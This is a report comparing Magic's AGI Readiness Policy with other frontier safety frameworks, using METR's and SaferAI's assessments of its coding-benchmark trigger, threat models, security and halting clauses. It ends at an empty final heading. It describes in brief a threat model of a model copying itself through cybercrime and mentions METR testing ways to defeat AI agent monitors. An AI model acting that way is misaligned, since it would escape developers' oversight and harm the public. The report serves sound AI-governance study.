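# How outside observers have assessed Magic's AGI Readiness Policy

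## What Magic's policy commits the company to

Magic, a company that trains AI models to write software, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024. The short document explains how Magic will check its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds any. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, and Magic's goal is to build it. Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI* says that Steinberger, the chief executive, started the company in 2022 after concluding that AGI was closer than he had thought. He wanted to automate the software engineering needed to get there. CapitalG's profile *Magic* names Sebastian De Ro as the other co-founder and describes Magic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Both firms are investors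 in Magic, so their descriptions are close to the company's own account of itself.

Magic's policy is what this report calls a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) says companies began publishing these policies in September of that year. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish one. Magic's policy was an early one, published two months later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three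 policies, and Magic's is among the nine that METR added afterwards.

Most frameworks follow a similar plan. The company picks its threat models, the ways it thinks an AI system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, it sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it says it will need stronger safeguards. It then runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A cursory test can miss much of what a model can do, so evaluators need capability elicitation, a deliberate effort to bring out all of the model's abilities through prompting, tools or further training.

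If the model crosses a threshold, Magic has to guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because a thief could use them to run the model without Magic's safeguards. Magic also has to add deployment mitigations, which are safeguards on the model in use, such as training it to refuse harmful requests or monitoring its outputs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the risk management group SaferAI, that a company should also state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm.

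Magic said it published the policy to prepare for AGI. It expects AGI to bring great value to society but thinks AI development could also bring catastrophic risks to public security and wellbeing. It called the 2024 text an "initial version", and there is no sign of a second. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list, gives update dates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but only a publication date for Magic. In December 2025, METR quoted the second or third version of those three companies' frameworks alongside Magic's original. Outside readers disagree about how substantial that original is.

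### A trigger for a fuller policy

The policy has two stages. In the first, Magic monitors how well its models write code. The second begins only if the models get good enough, and it requires Magic to finish the policy. Much of what Magic committed to in July 2024 was therefore a promise to write more of the policy later and a rule for deciding when.

That rule depends mainly on LiveCodeBench, a public test of coding ability built from problems on competitive programming websites. If a Magic model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, the company must add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" to the policy before substantially developing its models further or releasing such a model to the public.

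Why 50%? Magic printed the scores of the best public models at the time, which Stelling and colleagues reproduce:

| Model | LiveCodeBench score | Dates of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | 1 April 2024 to 1 June 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 43.9% | 1 May 2023 to 1 June 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 1 November 2023 to 1 June 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 version) | 38.8% | 1 May 2023 to 1 June 2024 |
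| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 38.1% | 1 December 2023 to 1 June 2024 |

A model that passed 50% in July 2024 would have beaten every model on the list, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only a little over one point short of that mark. The scores are for first attempts, and each model's score covers only problems that appeared after its estimated knowledge cut-off, to exclude any it may have seen in training. The ranking is therefore rough, because Claude's score is based on two months of problems and GPT-4 Turbo's on thirteen. Still, 50% was a fair marker for the frontier of mid-2024.

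Magic uses coding scores to judge whether its models are capable enough to risk "setting a new state-of-the-art in dangerous AI capabilities", because it optimises them for code and expects them to pull ahead there. Magic seems to reason that releasing a model adds little danger if the model is no better than what anyone can already use. This reasoning works tolerably well for hacking and AI research, where programming skill is a large part of the danger, but much less well for biological weapons, which the policy also covers.

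Magic's private software engineering benchmarks can also set off the trigger. Magic runs them on the leading public models as well as its own, and has set thresholds that it does not disclose. If its own model does significantly better than the public ones, Magic counts this as evidence that it may be breaking new ground, and the same duties follow. This comparison shifts as public models improve, but the threshold on the public benchmark stays at 50% until someone changes it. Once several public models have passed 50%, a Magic model could set off the public trigger while still well behind the frontier.

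Suppose a training run ends and the new model scores 52% on the coding benchmarks. Magic's engineering team, which runs the benchmarks, possibly with outside advisers, must immediately tell the company's leadership and board. Magic then starts running the dangerous capability evaluations it has developed. Those evaluations, rather than the coding scores, now determine when Magic must tighten security and add deployment mitigations. If adequate evaluations do not exist yet, Magic "will halt further model development" until they are ready. METR lists this clause among companies' commitments to stop developing a model under certain conditions.

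Magic says its expanded policy will add a public description of its mitigations and specify the level of mitigation that each of a range of dangerous capabilities would require. The company also promises guidelines for evaluation thresholds that apply during training, whereas the public check in the initial version comes at the end of a training run.

The clauses are not entirely consistent. One forbids "substantial" further development until the policy is complete, which presumably allows some. Another halts all further development, but only until the evaluations are ready. Magic could satisfy this second clause by finishing its tests and still owe the public a finished policy. A third clause, which contains no number, applies only to deployment. By the time Magic deploys a model that exceeds the current frontier of coding ability, it must have its evaluations and planned mitigations in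 place and have run the first round of tests.

### The four threat models

Magic monitors four dangers, which it calls Covered Threat Models, and may add more. It compares them to the risks in the White House's executive order on AI, which included easier access to biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Magic gives a capability threshold for each threat model but describes these thresholds as high-level and illustrative. An internal team is to develop the actual tests later, with input from relevant experts.

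Cyberoffense has the most concrete threshold. A model reaches it by being effective in real-world attacks, and Magic offers three markers of that:

- The model cuts a malicious expert's costs at least tenfold, either for breaking critical infrastructure or for discovering zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- The model helps someone get at classified information from a major government that was not accessible before.
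- An attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, spending three months and $1 million on computing, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

Magic joins these with semicolons and doesn't say whether one is enough. Presumably it is, since the expert and the undergraduate are different attackers. Magic also doesn't put a number on "substantial chance", but the time, the budget and the attacker's skill are specific enough that someone could design a test around them.

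A model reaches the threshold for AI research and development if it dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or can effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers. Magic worries that such a model could help to spread or strengthen other dangerous capabilities. According to METR's extracts, Anthropic uses almost the same words for the higher of its two thresholds. Magic's policy has no equivalent of Anthropic's lower threshold, which is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

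The capability in this threat model, replacing high-level machine learning researchers, is more or less Magic's product. Sequoia Capital describes the company's goal as automating AI research and code generation in order to "solve safe AGI". Magic can hope that its systems never reach the thresholds for the other three threat models, but reaching this one would be a sign that the company had succeeded.

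Magic's third threat model is autonomous replication and adaptation. The threshold is a model that, given its own weights and told to do so, could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies of itself. Because the model is told to do this, the threshold concerns its ability and leaves aside whether it would ever try on its own. Few companies set a threshold for this ability. OpenAI, for instance, lists it as a research category, which means OpenAI thinks it needs more study before anyone can measure it rigorously.

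Magic's policy lists biological weapons assistance last and describes it as "potentially" a concern. The threshold is expert-level guidance that makes biological weapons easier to develop or more severe. A model would meet it by enabling a non-expert with bad intentions to synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to synthesise a novel biological threat. OpenAI splits similar cases across two levels and attaches stricter safeguards to the expert one. Magic has a single level, so it has no way to record that a model is partway to the threshold.

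### What Magic would do about a dangerous model

Magic particularly emphasises protecting its weights because refusal training and output monitoring generally work only while the model is securely in the company's possession. It promises two measures, based on recommendations in a report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights. One is to harden security until theft is extremely difficult for non-state attackers and, eventually, for states. The other is to restrict internal access to training environments, code and model parameters. Magic does not name a target from RAND's scale of security levels, whereas Google DeepMind does so for its own thresholds. Both measures are due only "if and when" Magic sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the threat models.

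If the evaluations show a dangerous capability, Magic must also have deployment mitigations in place before it makes the model widely available. Magic presents its plans for these as a sketch and gives two examples of what it "might employ". The first is harm refusal, which means training models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, such as writing a cybersecurity exploit. The second is output monitoring, for instance with classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's answers for serious misuse. Magic adds that automated detection may also cover use inside the company, and that it will probably need other kinds of mitigation.

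If the risk under any threat model passes a "red-line", Magic will take safety measures that can go as far as delaying or pausing development until it has mitigated or contained the capability. Unlike the halt described earlier, which a coding score triggers if the tests are missing, this pause applies when the tests exist and the results are bad. Magic does not define where the red line lies, so someone at the company will have to judge when a model has crossed it.

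### The board's role and the case for waiting

Magic commits to appointing a staff member who will report to its board of directors every quarter. The reports will cover the company's progress in implementing the policy and its models' current scores on the public and private benchmarks. Magic does not commit to publishing them.

The board must also approve changes to the trigger, "with input from external security and AI safety advisers", but Magic gives the advisers no veto. Magic expects that evidence may emerge over time that models above the current thresholds can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk, in which case it may raise the 50% figure. It may also replace the benchmarks.

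Magic says it leaves so much for later because it values commitments that "hold true over time" and wants to base them on the latest models and analyses of threats "rather than speculations". This reasoning has some merit, since a small company whose models trail the frontier would be guessing if it wrote detailed safeguards for abilities it had never observed. METR treats the approach as a pattern among companies that have not yet trained and deployed frontier models, which commit to intensive testing only once their models get close to the frontier. The Emirati company G42 similarly starts with preliminary benchmarks and tests in depth only if those cannot rule out a hazardous capability.

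Stelling and colleagues object that the planning should happen before development, in case a model turns out to be riskier than its developer expected. The halt clause partly answers this objection, because it bars Magic from further improving a model it cannot test. But the model's weights already exist by then, and the policy requires the stronger protection for them only after Magic has seen evidence of danger. Until then, the weights stay under ordinary security while Magic builds and runs the missing evaluations.

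## How METR and other surveys have classified the policy

Magic's policy leaves so much for later that anyone surveying frontier safety frameworks first had to decide whether to count it as one. In August 2024, the first edition of METR's *Common Elements* compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and mentioned Magic's only in a footnote, as "another relevant policy". Magic's policy was still in the footnote when METR updated the comparison that November.

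METR limited the main text to detailed public commitments that covered what companies had agreed to at the Seoul summit: assessing risks, setting thresholds, planning mitigations and deciding in advance what to do if a model crosses a threshold. It did not say why it left Magic out. The most likely reason is lack of detail, since Magic's policy outlined most of these commitments but spelled out few of them fully.

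In contrast, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) counted Magic's policy as a framework in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They said in September 2024 that "only four companies" had published one, and Magic was the fourth. They define a framework as a risk management policy meant to keep the risks of frontier AI at an acceptable level. It typically covers how a company identifies, assesses and mitigates risks, and how it makes sure it follows its own rules. Magic's policy includes something on each of these, so it qualifies even though much of the detail is still to come. Including it did not imply approval. They proposed seven criteria, graded from A to F, but published only sample grades for unnamed frameworks.

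In March 2025 METR moved Magic into the main text as one of twelve companies with a policy. Magic hadn't published a new version, but eight other companies had published policies by then, and METR now asked how many of the elements in the original three policies also appeared in the rest. Companies still had to meet some standard to be included. METR left out IBM, for example, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and named six organisations that had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework.

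The December 2025 edition is the latest on METR's list of updates, which runs to November 2026. Much of what METR published in 2026 looks at single companies, but none of the entries on the list concerns Magic. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

### Seven elements out of nine

METR checks each policy for nine elements. Magic's policy has seven in both 2025 editions, while those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine. The middle column below gives the number of policies with each element in March 2025.

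| Element | Policies (of 12) | Magic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes: illustrative levels for four threat models |
| Model weight security | 11 | Yes: two general measures |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | Yes: two examples |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | Yes: if tests are missing or a red line is passed |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | No |
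| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Yes: once coding scores near the frontier |
| Accountability | 10 | Yes: quarterly reports to the board |
| Updating the policy | 12 | Yes: with board approval |

Magic ranks eighth by total number of elements in the March results. G42, Microsoft and the three largest developers each have nine, and Meta and Amazon each have eight. Naver and xAI rank below Magic with five each, followed by Cohere and Nvidia with three each.

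These totals don't measure how strong a policy is, because METR records only whether each element is present. G42 gets full marks for halting with a single sentence, which requires it to restrict deployment if it can't reach the deployment safeguards a model needs, and to pause development if it can't reach the necessary security level. Anthropic gets the same marks for a sequence of steps that starts with interim safeguards and can end with withdrawing the model and deleting its weights. METR calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and states on its index page, *Published company policies*, that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance.

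A second table, which lists threat models, has the same limitation. METR finds that the most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberoffense and automated AI research. Magic covers all three, as well as autonomous replication. Its list was broader than Anthropic's, which at the time had no threshold for cyberattacks and only promised to investigate them. But Anthropic had already written and run tests for the threats it listed, while Magic had promised to develop some.

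The more important missing element is capability elicitation. Anthropic commits to testing versions of its models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and assumes that attackers may steal the weights. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound. METR quotes nothing from Magic on the subject. Magic doesn't say how much effort its engineers must put into elicitation, which affects its trigger as well as its later tests. A model that scores 45% on a coding benchmark with little effort might pass 50% with better prompting.

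### Does Magic promise to halt deployment?

The other gap is less convincing. METR does not credit Magic with a condition for halting deployment, which METR defines as a commitment to stop deploying a model if worrying capabilities emerge before adequate mitigations are in place. But under other headings in the same edition, METR quotes two passages in which Magic seems to promise much the same thing.

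In one commitment, Magic promises to test any model beyond the coding frontier and ensure "sufficient protective measures" before releasing it publicly. The other requires deployment mitigations before "wide use" once tests reveal a danger. Magic would therefore have to hold back a dangerous model if it had no mitigations.

Other companies received the credit for no more than this. Naver, a South Korean internet company, says that it should deploy AI systems only if their safeguards have proved effective. METR added xAI to the element in December because of two test scores that a model must achieve before release: it must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. OpenAI's entry is weaker still. In the passages quoted, an internal advisory group can recommend more safeguards, but the chief executive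 or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

METR's own earlier reading also counts against the omission. In its August 2024 footnote, METR described Magic as committed to not deploying frontier coding models without first testing them "and enacting mitigations". (In the November version it dropped the mention of mitigations.)

By the standard METR applied to the other companies, Magic should probably have eight elements. METR's decision has some basis. Unlike Anthropic, Magic never mentions withdrawing a model already in use, and the words "wide use" leave room for a limited release to chosen customers. But Naver's passage doesn't mention withdrawal either.

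### How the wording compares

The December 2025 edition also allows a closer comparison, because METR quotes the companies directly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. All three are later than Magic's policy, so the companies had more experience to draw on.

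In its threshold for AI research, Magic doesn't say how fast a "dramatic acceleration" has to be, or how many researchers a model must replace and at what cost. Google DeepMind's threshold for replacement is more definite. A model must be able to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. DeepMind's threshold for acceleration is as vague as Magic's, requiring only that progress speed up "substantially" from historical rates.

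OpenAI has the most measurable version. A model reaches the lower level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach the higher level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Someone outside the company could at least argue about whether OpenAI had reached that level, but Magic's wording provides little basis for such an argument.

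Magic's promise to make theft of its model weights "extremely difficult" for non-state actors is ambitious, but Magic gives little detail about how anyone would know whether it had succeeded. For models that give substantial help with cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 on RAND's security scale, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professional attackers. It recommends level 3, meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, for models that accelerate AI research. Magic's goal for non-state actors is therefore higher than what Google DeepMind recommends for a model that poses the same kind of danger.

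Anthropic's policy is stronger than Magic's on checking security. It lists the attackers Anthropic must withstand, including hacktivists, criminal groups and its own employees, and the evidence Anthropic needs before it can say it meets its standard. That evidence includes plans for audits of whether security controls work in practice, independent validation of its threat modelling and attacks staged by outside experts. Magic could make its security just as thorough, but its policy doesn't require anyone to verify that it has.

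Magic fares better in the comparison on halting development. METR quotes its promise to stop if its tests for dangerous capabilities aren't ready, and quotes nothing similar from the other three. Their clauses apply later, when tests have found a dangerous capability and the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic would pause training of a model that matched or exceeded one already requiring stronger security, until that security was in place. OpenAI would halt development at its highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

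Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider the risk of continuing acceptable. A model's security may have reached the recommended level, or Google DeepMind may judge it adequate because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. Magic's clause for this later problem is vague in a different way, because it depends on the undefined red line.

### Benchmarks first, tests later

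METR singles out Magic and xAI for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the twelve companies it surveyed. But the two companies use benchmarks quite differently. xAI measures how a model behaves, such as how often it answers a dangerous question, and uses the results to help decide whether it may release the model. Magic's 50% threshold applies to a model's coding score, which doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

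METR more usefully groups Magic with G42 and Microsoft as companies that put off intensive testing until their models near the frontier. Running simpler checks before intensive ones is not unusual in itself. Even Anthropic, in the version of its policy that METR quotes, ran a full assessment only when a preliminary one showed that a model was notably more capable than the last one tested.

Magic's preliminary check is the narrowest of the group because it covers only coding ability. It would miss a model that was poor at coding but good at biology, though a company that trains its models to program is perhaps unlikely to produce one. G42's method might catch such a model because it starts with benchmarks relevant to each hazardous capability. G42 presumes that its model is safe only if the model does worse than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold.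 Microsoft checks during and after pre-training and before deployment, and repeats the check at least every six months to catch improvements made after training.

### What has changed since the comparison

Anthropic replaced the version that METR quoted with version 3.0 in February 2026, and had reached version 3.4 by July. It had described the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

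Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for AI research, which had been very close to Magic's. "Dramatic acceleration" now means twice the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) because the yearly gains multiply. Magic could adopt this definition to fill one of the larger gaps in its own threshold.

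OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It adds to the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Magic's promise to halt has no such condition. The clause looked ordinary in 2024 but, as written, is now firmer than some of those METR compared it with, because the other developers changed theirs.

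The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't cover Magic. In 2026 the Institute chose nine companies, mainly by how capable their models are, while also considering region and continued investment. It tells four of them, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish a full safety framework. A company can therefore get a grade without having a framework, which Magic does have. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project assessing how AI companies work to avert catastrophe, was last updated in September 2025, so it doesn't offer a current assessment either.

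## How SaferAI scored the policy against its peers

METR credited Magic with seven of nine elements but didn't judge how well Magic had written them. Stelling and colleagues did, and they gave the policy 11%. That placed Magic tenth of twelve companies, ahead of only Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Google DeepMind fifth with 20%.

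These scores are from a revised version of the study, which first appeared in December 2025. The revision lowered several companies' totals by a point but left Magic's unchanged.

### How the scoring works

Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on how high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage danger. A company that follows this approach starts by setting a risk tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage.

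Nobody can measure that chance directly, so the company also chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how high the risk is, such as a model's score on a test. The company sets a level for each indicator and decides in advance how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches that level. It can measure the safeguards by, for example, counting how many harmful requests the model refuses. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company stops until they are.

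The study divides this process into 65 criteria and groups them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would make it act.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, along with the tests of both models and safeguards.
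- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion has its own weight and gets one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for an adequate treatment with important gaps.

Companies also lose marks for wording that leaves them free not to act. In August 2025, for instance, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues lowered its marks for incident response, information sharing and outside checks on its safeguards.

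### Magic's marks

| Dimension | Magic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 12% | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 14% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 10% | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| Total | 11% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

Magic scores close to the median on the first two dimensions and far below it on the other two. Its weakest dimension is risk treatment, where it also left the most detail for later.

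The 12% for risk identification combines three scores. Magic gets 25% for known risks, which is the average of 50% for its list of threat models and 0% for explaining what it left out. (The list doesn't include chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, or manipulation.) It gets 0% for unknown risks because it has no plan to search its models for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Finally, it gets 4% for risk modeling, which means working out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to a catastrophe. Known risks and risk modeling each have a weight of 0.4, and unknown risks have a weight of 0.2:

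0.4 × 25% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.4 × 4% = 11.6%

The study reports a score of 12%. The score is low partly because of a weakness shared across the industry, since no company scored above 10% for unknown risks.

Magic scored zero on 38 of the 65 criteria. Its best mark was 50%, which it got five times.

### Criticisms of the wording

The sharpest criticism is of the policy's trigger, a 50% score on LiveCodeBench. Stelling and colleagues treat this score as Magic's main risk indicator and object that the choice of benchmark "seems arbitrary" without more justification. Magic's stated reason is that it optimises its models for code, but this doesn't explain how a given score relates to danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* similarly finds that many companies' frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world effects.

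The study is a little harsh on Magic's risk indicators because it judges them by the coding benchmarks alone. Magic also has capability thresholds, such as a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws, which are much better signs of danger than a coding score. The study counts these thresholds only as a rough attempt at a risk tolerance. But when Google DeepMind made its own capability thresholds less precise, the study marked it down on both risk indicators and risk tolerance.

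If Magic's thresholds had counted under both, its score for describing its risk indicators might have risen from 25% to 50%, the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. That would have added about half a percentage point to its total score.

Stelling and colleagues also want Magic to describe its private benchmarks, so that outsiders can see what the secret thresholds measure. Magic could describe the kinds of task involved without revealing the questions, which it has good reason to keep private because a model could otherwise be trained on them.

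SaferAI gives Magic's safeguards low marks because Magic says little about them. Magic names two deployment mitigations that it "might employ", and gets 25% on the criterion of setting a standard that such measures must meet. On security, Magic gets 50% for aiming to make its model weights extremely difficult to steal, compared with 10% for OpenAI on the same criterion. But Magic gets 10% for the security measures themselves, because phrases such as "robust security controls" are too vague, while Anthropic and OpenAI each get 50% for theirs.

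Magic promises to have enough protection to continue "in a safe manner" before it releases a model beyond the coding frontier. It doesn't define this phrase, so nobody outside the company could show that the protection was inadequate. SaferAI gives Magic 10% for showing that its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable, the same score as Anthropic. OpenAI gets 25% and Google DeepMind gets 50%.

Magic gets 25% for its promises to pause. Stelling and colleagues accept that Magic has a clear policy of halting development if its tests aren't ready, but they object that it sets no explicit level for the "red-line" that would force a later pause and doesn't explain when that pause could safely end. Anthropic and OpenAI get 50% and Google DeepMind gets 10%, although Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

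Magic also scores lower than its peers on assurance processes, which are ways to show that a model won't do harm even though it could. They apply to models that might cause harm on their own, without a malicious user, as in Magic's threat model of autonomous replication. Magic gets 5%, against 14% for Anthropic, 22% for Google DeepMind and 30% for OpenAI. None of these scores is high, because researchers are still working out how to provide such evidence.

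### Sharing results and challenging decisions

Magic gets 0% for sharing the results of its evaluations, compared with 90% for Anthropic, 75% for OpenAI and 50% for Google DeepMind. It doesn't promise to publish the results or to tell a government if a model crosses a threshold. Magic is also the only one of the twelve to get 0% for sharing information with other companies and governments, though OpenAI gets only 10%. These omissions would be easy to fix, because Magic could promise to notify a government about a dangerous model long before it had one.

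Magic's score of 50% on a related criterion, telling outsiders about its risks, looks generous. Stelling and colleagues group Magic with companies that have promised to publish documentation for their models, but the only evidence they quote from Magic is its list of threat models. That list describes risks in general and does not commit Magic to disclosing anything about any particular model.

Magic doesn't name a person responsible for each risk and has no executive to oversee risk management. It doesn't provide for an internal audit or a way to report policy violations without retaliation. Anthropic gets 90% for its reporting system, which lets staff raise concerns anonymously and protects them from retaliation.

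A small company can reasonably do without some of this. It may not need a separate risk committee if the same few people would sit on it. But protecting staff who report a problem takes little effort at a company of any size, and it would be especially useful at Magic, where employees may be the only people who know that a model has passed a private threshold.

SaferAI gives Magic 10% for reporting risk to senior management and the board, and 10% for the board's oversight. Naver gets 90% for oversight because its board, or the board's risk committee, makes the final decisions. Magic does better on deciding whether to proceed with a model, where it gets 50%, the same as Google DeepMind.

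### Where Magic did better

SaferAI gives Magic 25% for putting numbers on its risk indicators, which ties it with Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon for the highest mark. Google DeepMind gets 10%. Magic's threshold of 50% on a named public test is easy to check, even if it is a weak measure of danger.

Magic also scores higher than Anthropic on risk tolerance, with 9% against 7%. The difference comes from Magic's cyberoffense threshold, which refers to a "substantial chance" of a successful attack. The phrase is vague, but Magic was one of only three companies to earn any credit for including a probability. No company stated a complete risk tolerance in numbers.

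Stelling and colleagues praise Magic most for letting outsiders vet its evaluation methods. Magic scores 25% here, tied with G42 for the highest mark, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get 10%. The evidence is fairly thin. Magic says that relevant experts will contribute to its dangerous capability evaluations and that outside advisers will have a say when the board changes the benchmarks. It doesn't say whether the experts will review the finished tests or only help write them, or how it will make sure they are independent.

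The most surprising result is for evaluation frequency, where Magic gets 50%, OpenAI 0% and Google DeepMind 10%. Stelling and colleagues say Magic earned its score by conducting evaluations at least once a quarter. But the passages they quote don't quite support this. In them, Magic promises to monitor its systems "continuously" with public and private benchmarks, and to give its board a quarterly report on how well its systems currently perform on them.

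Magic can't report current scores without running the benchmarks fairly often, so a quarterly coding test is a reasonable inference. But it isn't reasonable to infer a quarterly test for dangerous capabilities, because Magic doesn't have to run those tests until a model sets off the trigger, and the quoted passages don't require it to repeat them every three months afterwards.

The criterion is also stricter than one would guess from the mark. To do well, a company should regularly repeat its evaluations with as much capability elicitation as possible, in case new techniques reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. Magic gets 0% for elicitation, while Google DeepMind gets 50%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 90%. Google DeepMind gets its 10% for frequency for a vague promise to test "regularly", but those tests are for dangerous capabilities. Magic's lead over Google DeepMind on this criterion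 is therefore weak evidence of which company would notice a dangerous model sooner.

Removing the credit entirely would cut Magic's total by about 0.6 percentage points, to roughly 10%. That is close to the half point Magic might have gained if its capability thresholds had counted as risk indicators, so the effects of the two decisions nearly cancel out.

### How much the scores can show

Magic scored 11% in SaferAI's ratings, which measure companies against an ideal drawn from mature industries. None of the twelve companies did well, and even Anthropic got barely a third of the marks. A more realistic standard is 54%, the score a company would get by matching the best mark any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. Magic's score is about a fifth of that.

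On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company other than the leaders in AI capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). For example, Nvidia did best on risk culture, and Naver tied for first on board oversight. A company can write a good policy without having a frontier model, though Stelling and colleagues point out that ambitious promises may be easier to make when a company doesn't expect to have to keep them soon.

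They also say that vague wording is less of a problem if a framework is mainly a way for a company to develop its own approach. Magic's case for waiting until it has better evidence fits that purpose. The wording matters more if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to its promises, as they are under laws that penalize companies for breaking their frameworks.

The study scores only published frameworks, so it can't show whether Magic does more or less than its policy requires. SaferAI's first round of ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and documentation for individual models. SaferAI dropped these partly because they favoured large companies, which publish more. The change probably helped Magic relative to the biggest developers, but a written promise is weak evidence of what a company does. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments,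 which found that companies did worst at keeping those on model weight security, the safeguard Magic emphasises most.

A new framework can considerably change a company's ranking. The news site Semafor reported in July 2025 that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024. SaferAI had also changed its method, so Meta's new framework may not explain all of the gain. SaferAI was still judging Magic on its original policy.

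The marks also depend on judgment. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Some marks still changed between the two versions of the study, though none of Magic's 65 did. OpenAI's mark for promises to pause rose from 25% to 50% and Meta's fell from 75% to 50%, although neither company had published a new framework.

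SaferAI puts Google DeepMind well behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave all three companies the same grade for their safety frameworks, a C+. The two assessments differ even though the Institute has used SaferAI's ratings as one of its sources.

Magic's one-point lead over Naver is therefore too small to mean much. Its seven-point gap below the median is more meaningful, because raising a single mark by one step seldom adds more than a point to the total. Magic would need better marks on many criteria to reach the median.

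SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses, because it helped write G42's framework. G42 came third with 24% and did best on decision-making and auditing. A framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to include what SaferAI looks for, so G42's high position deserves some caution. Without G42, the median would still be 18%, and Magic would still be ahead of only Naver and Cohere.

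## Whether the policy can be enforced and what Magic has reported

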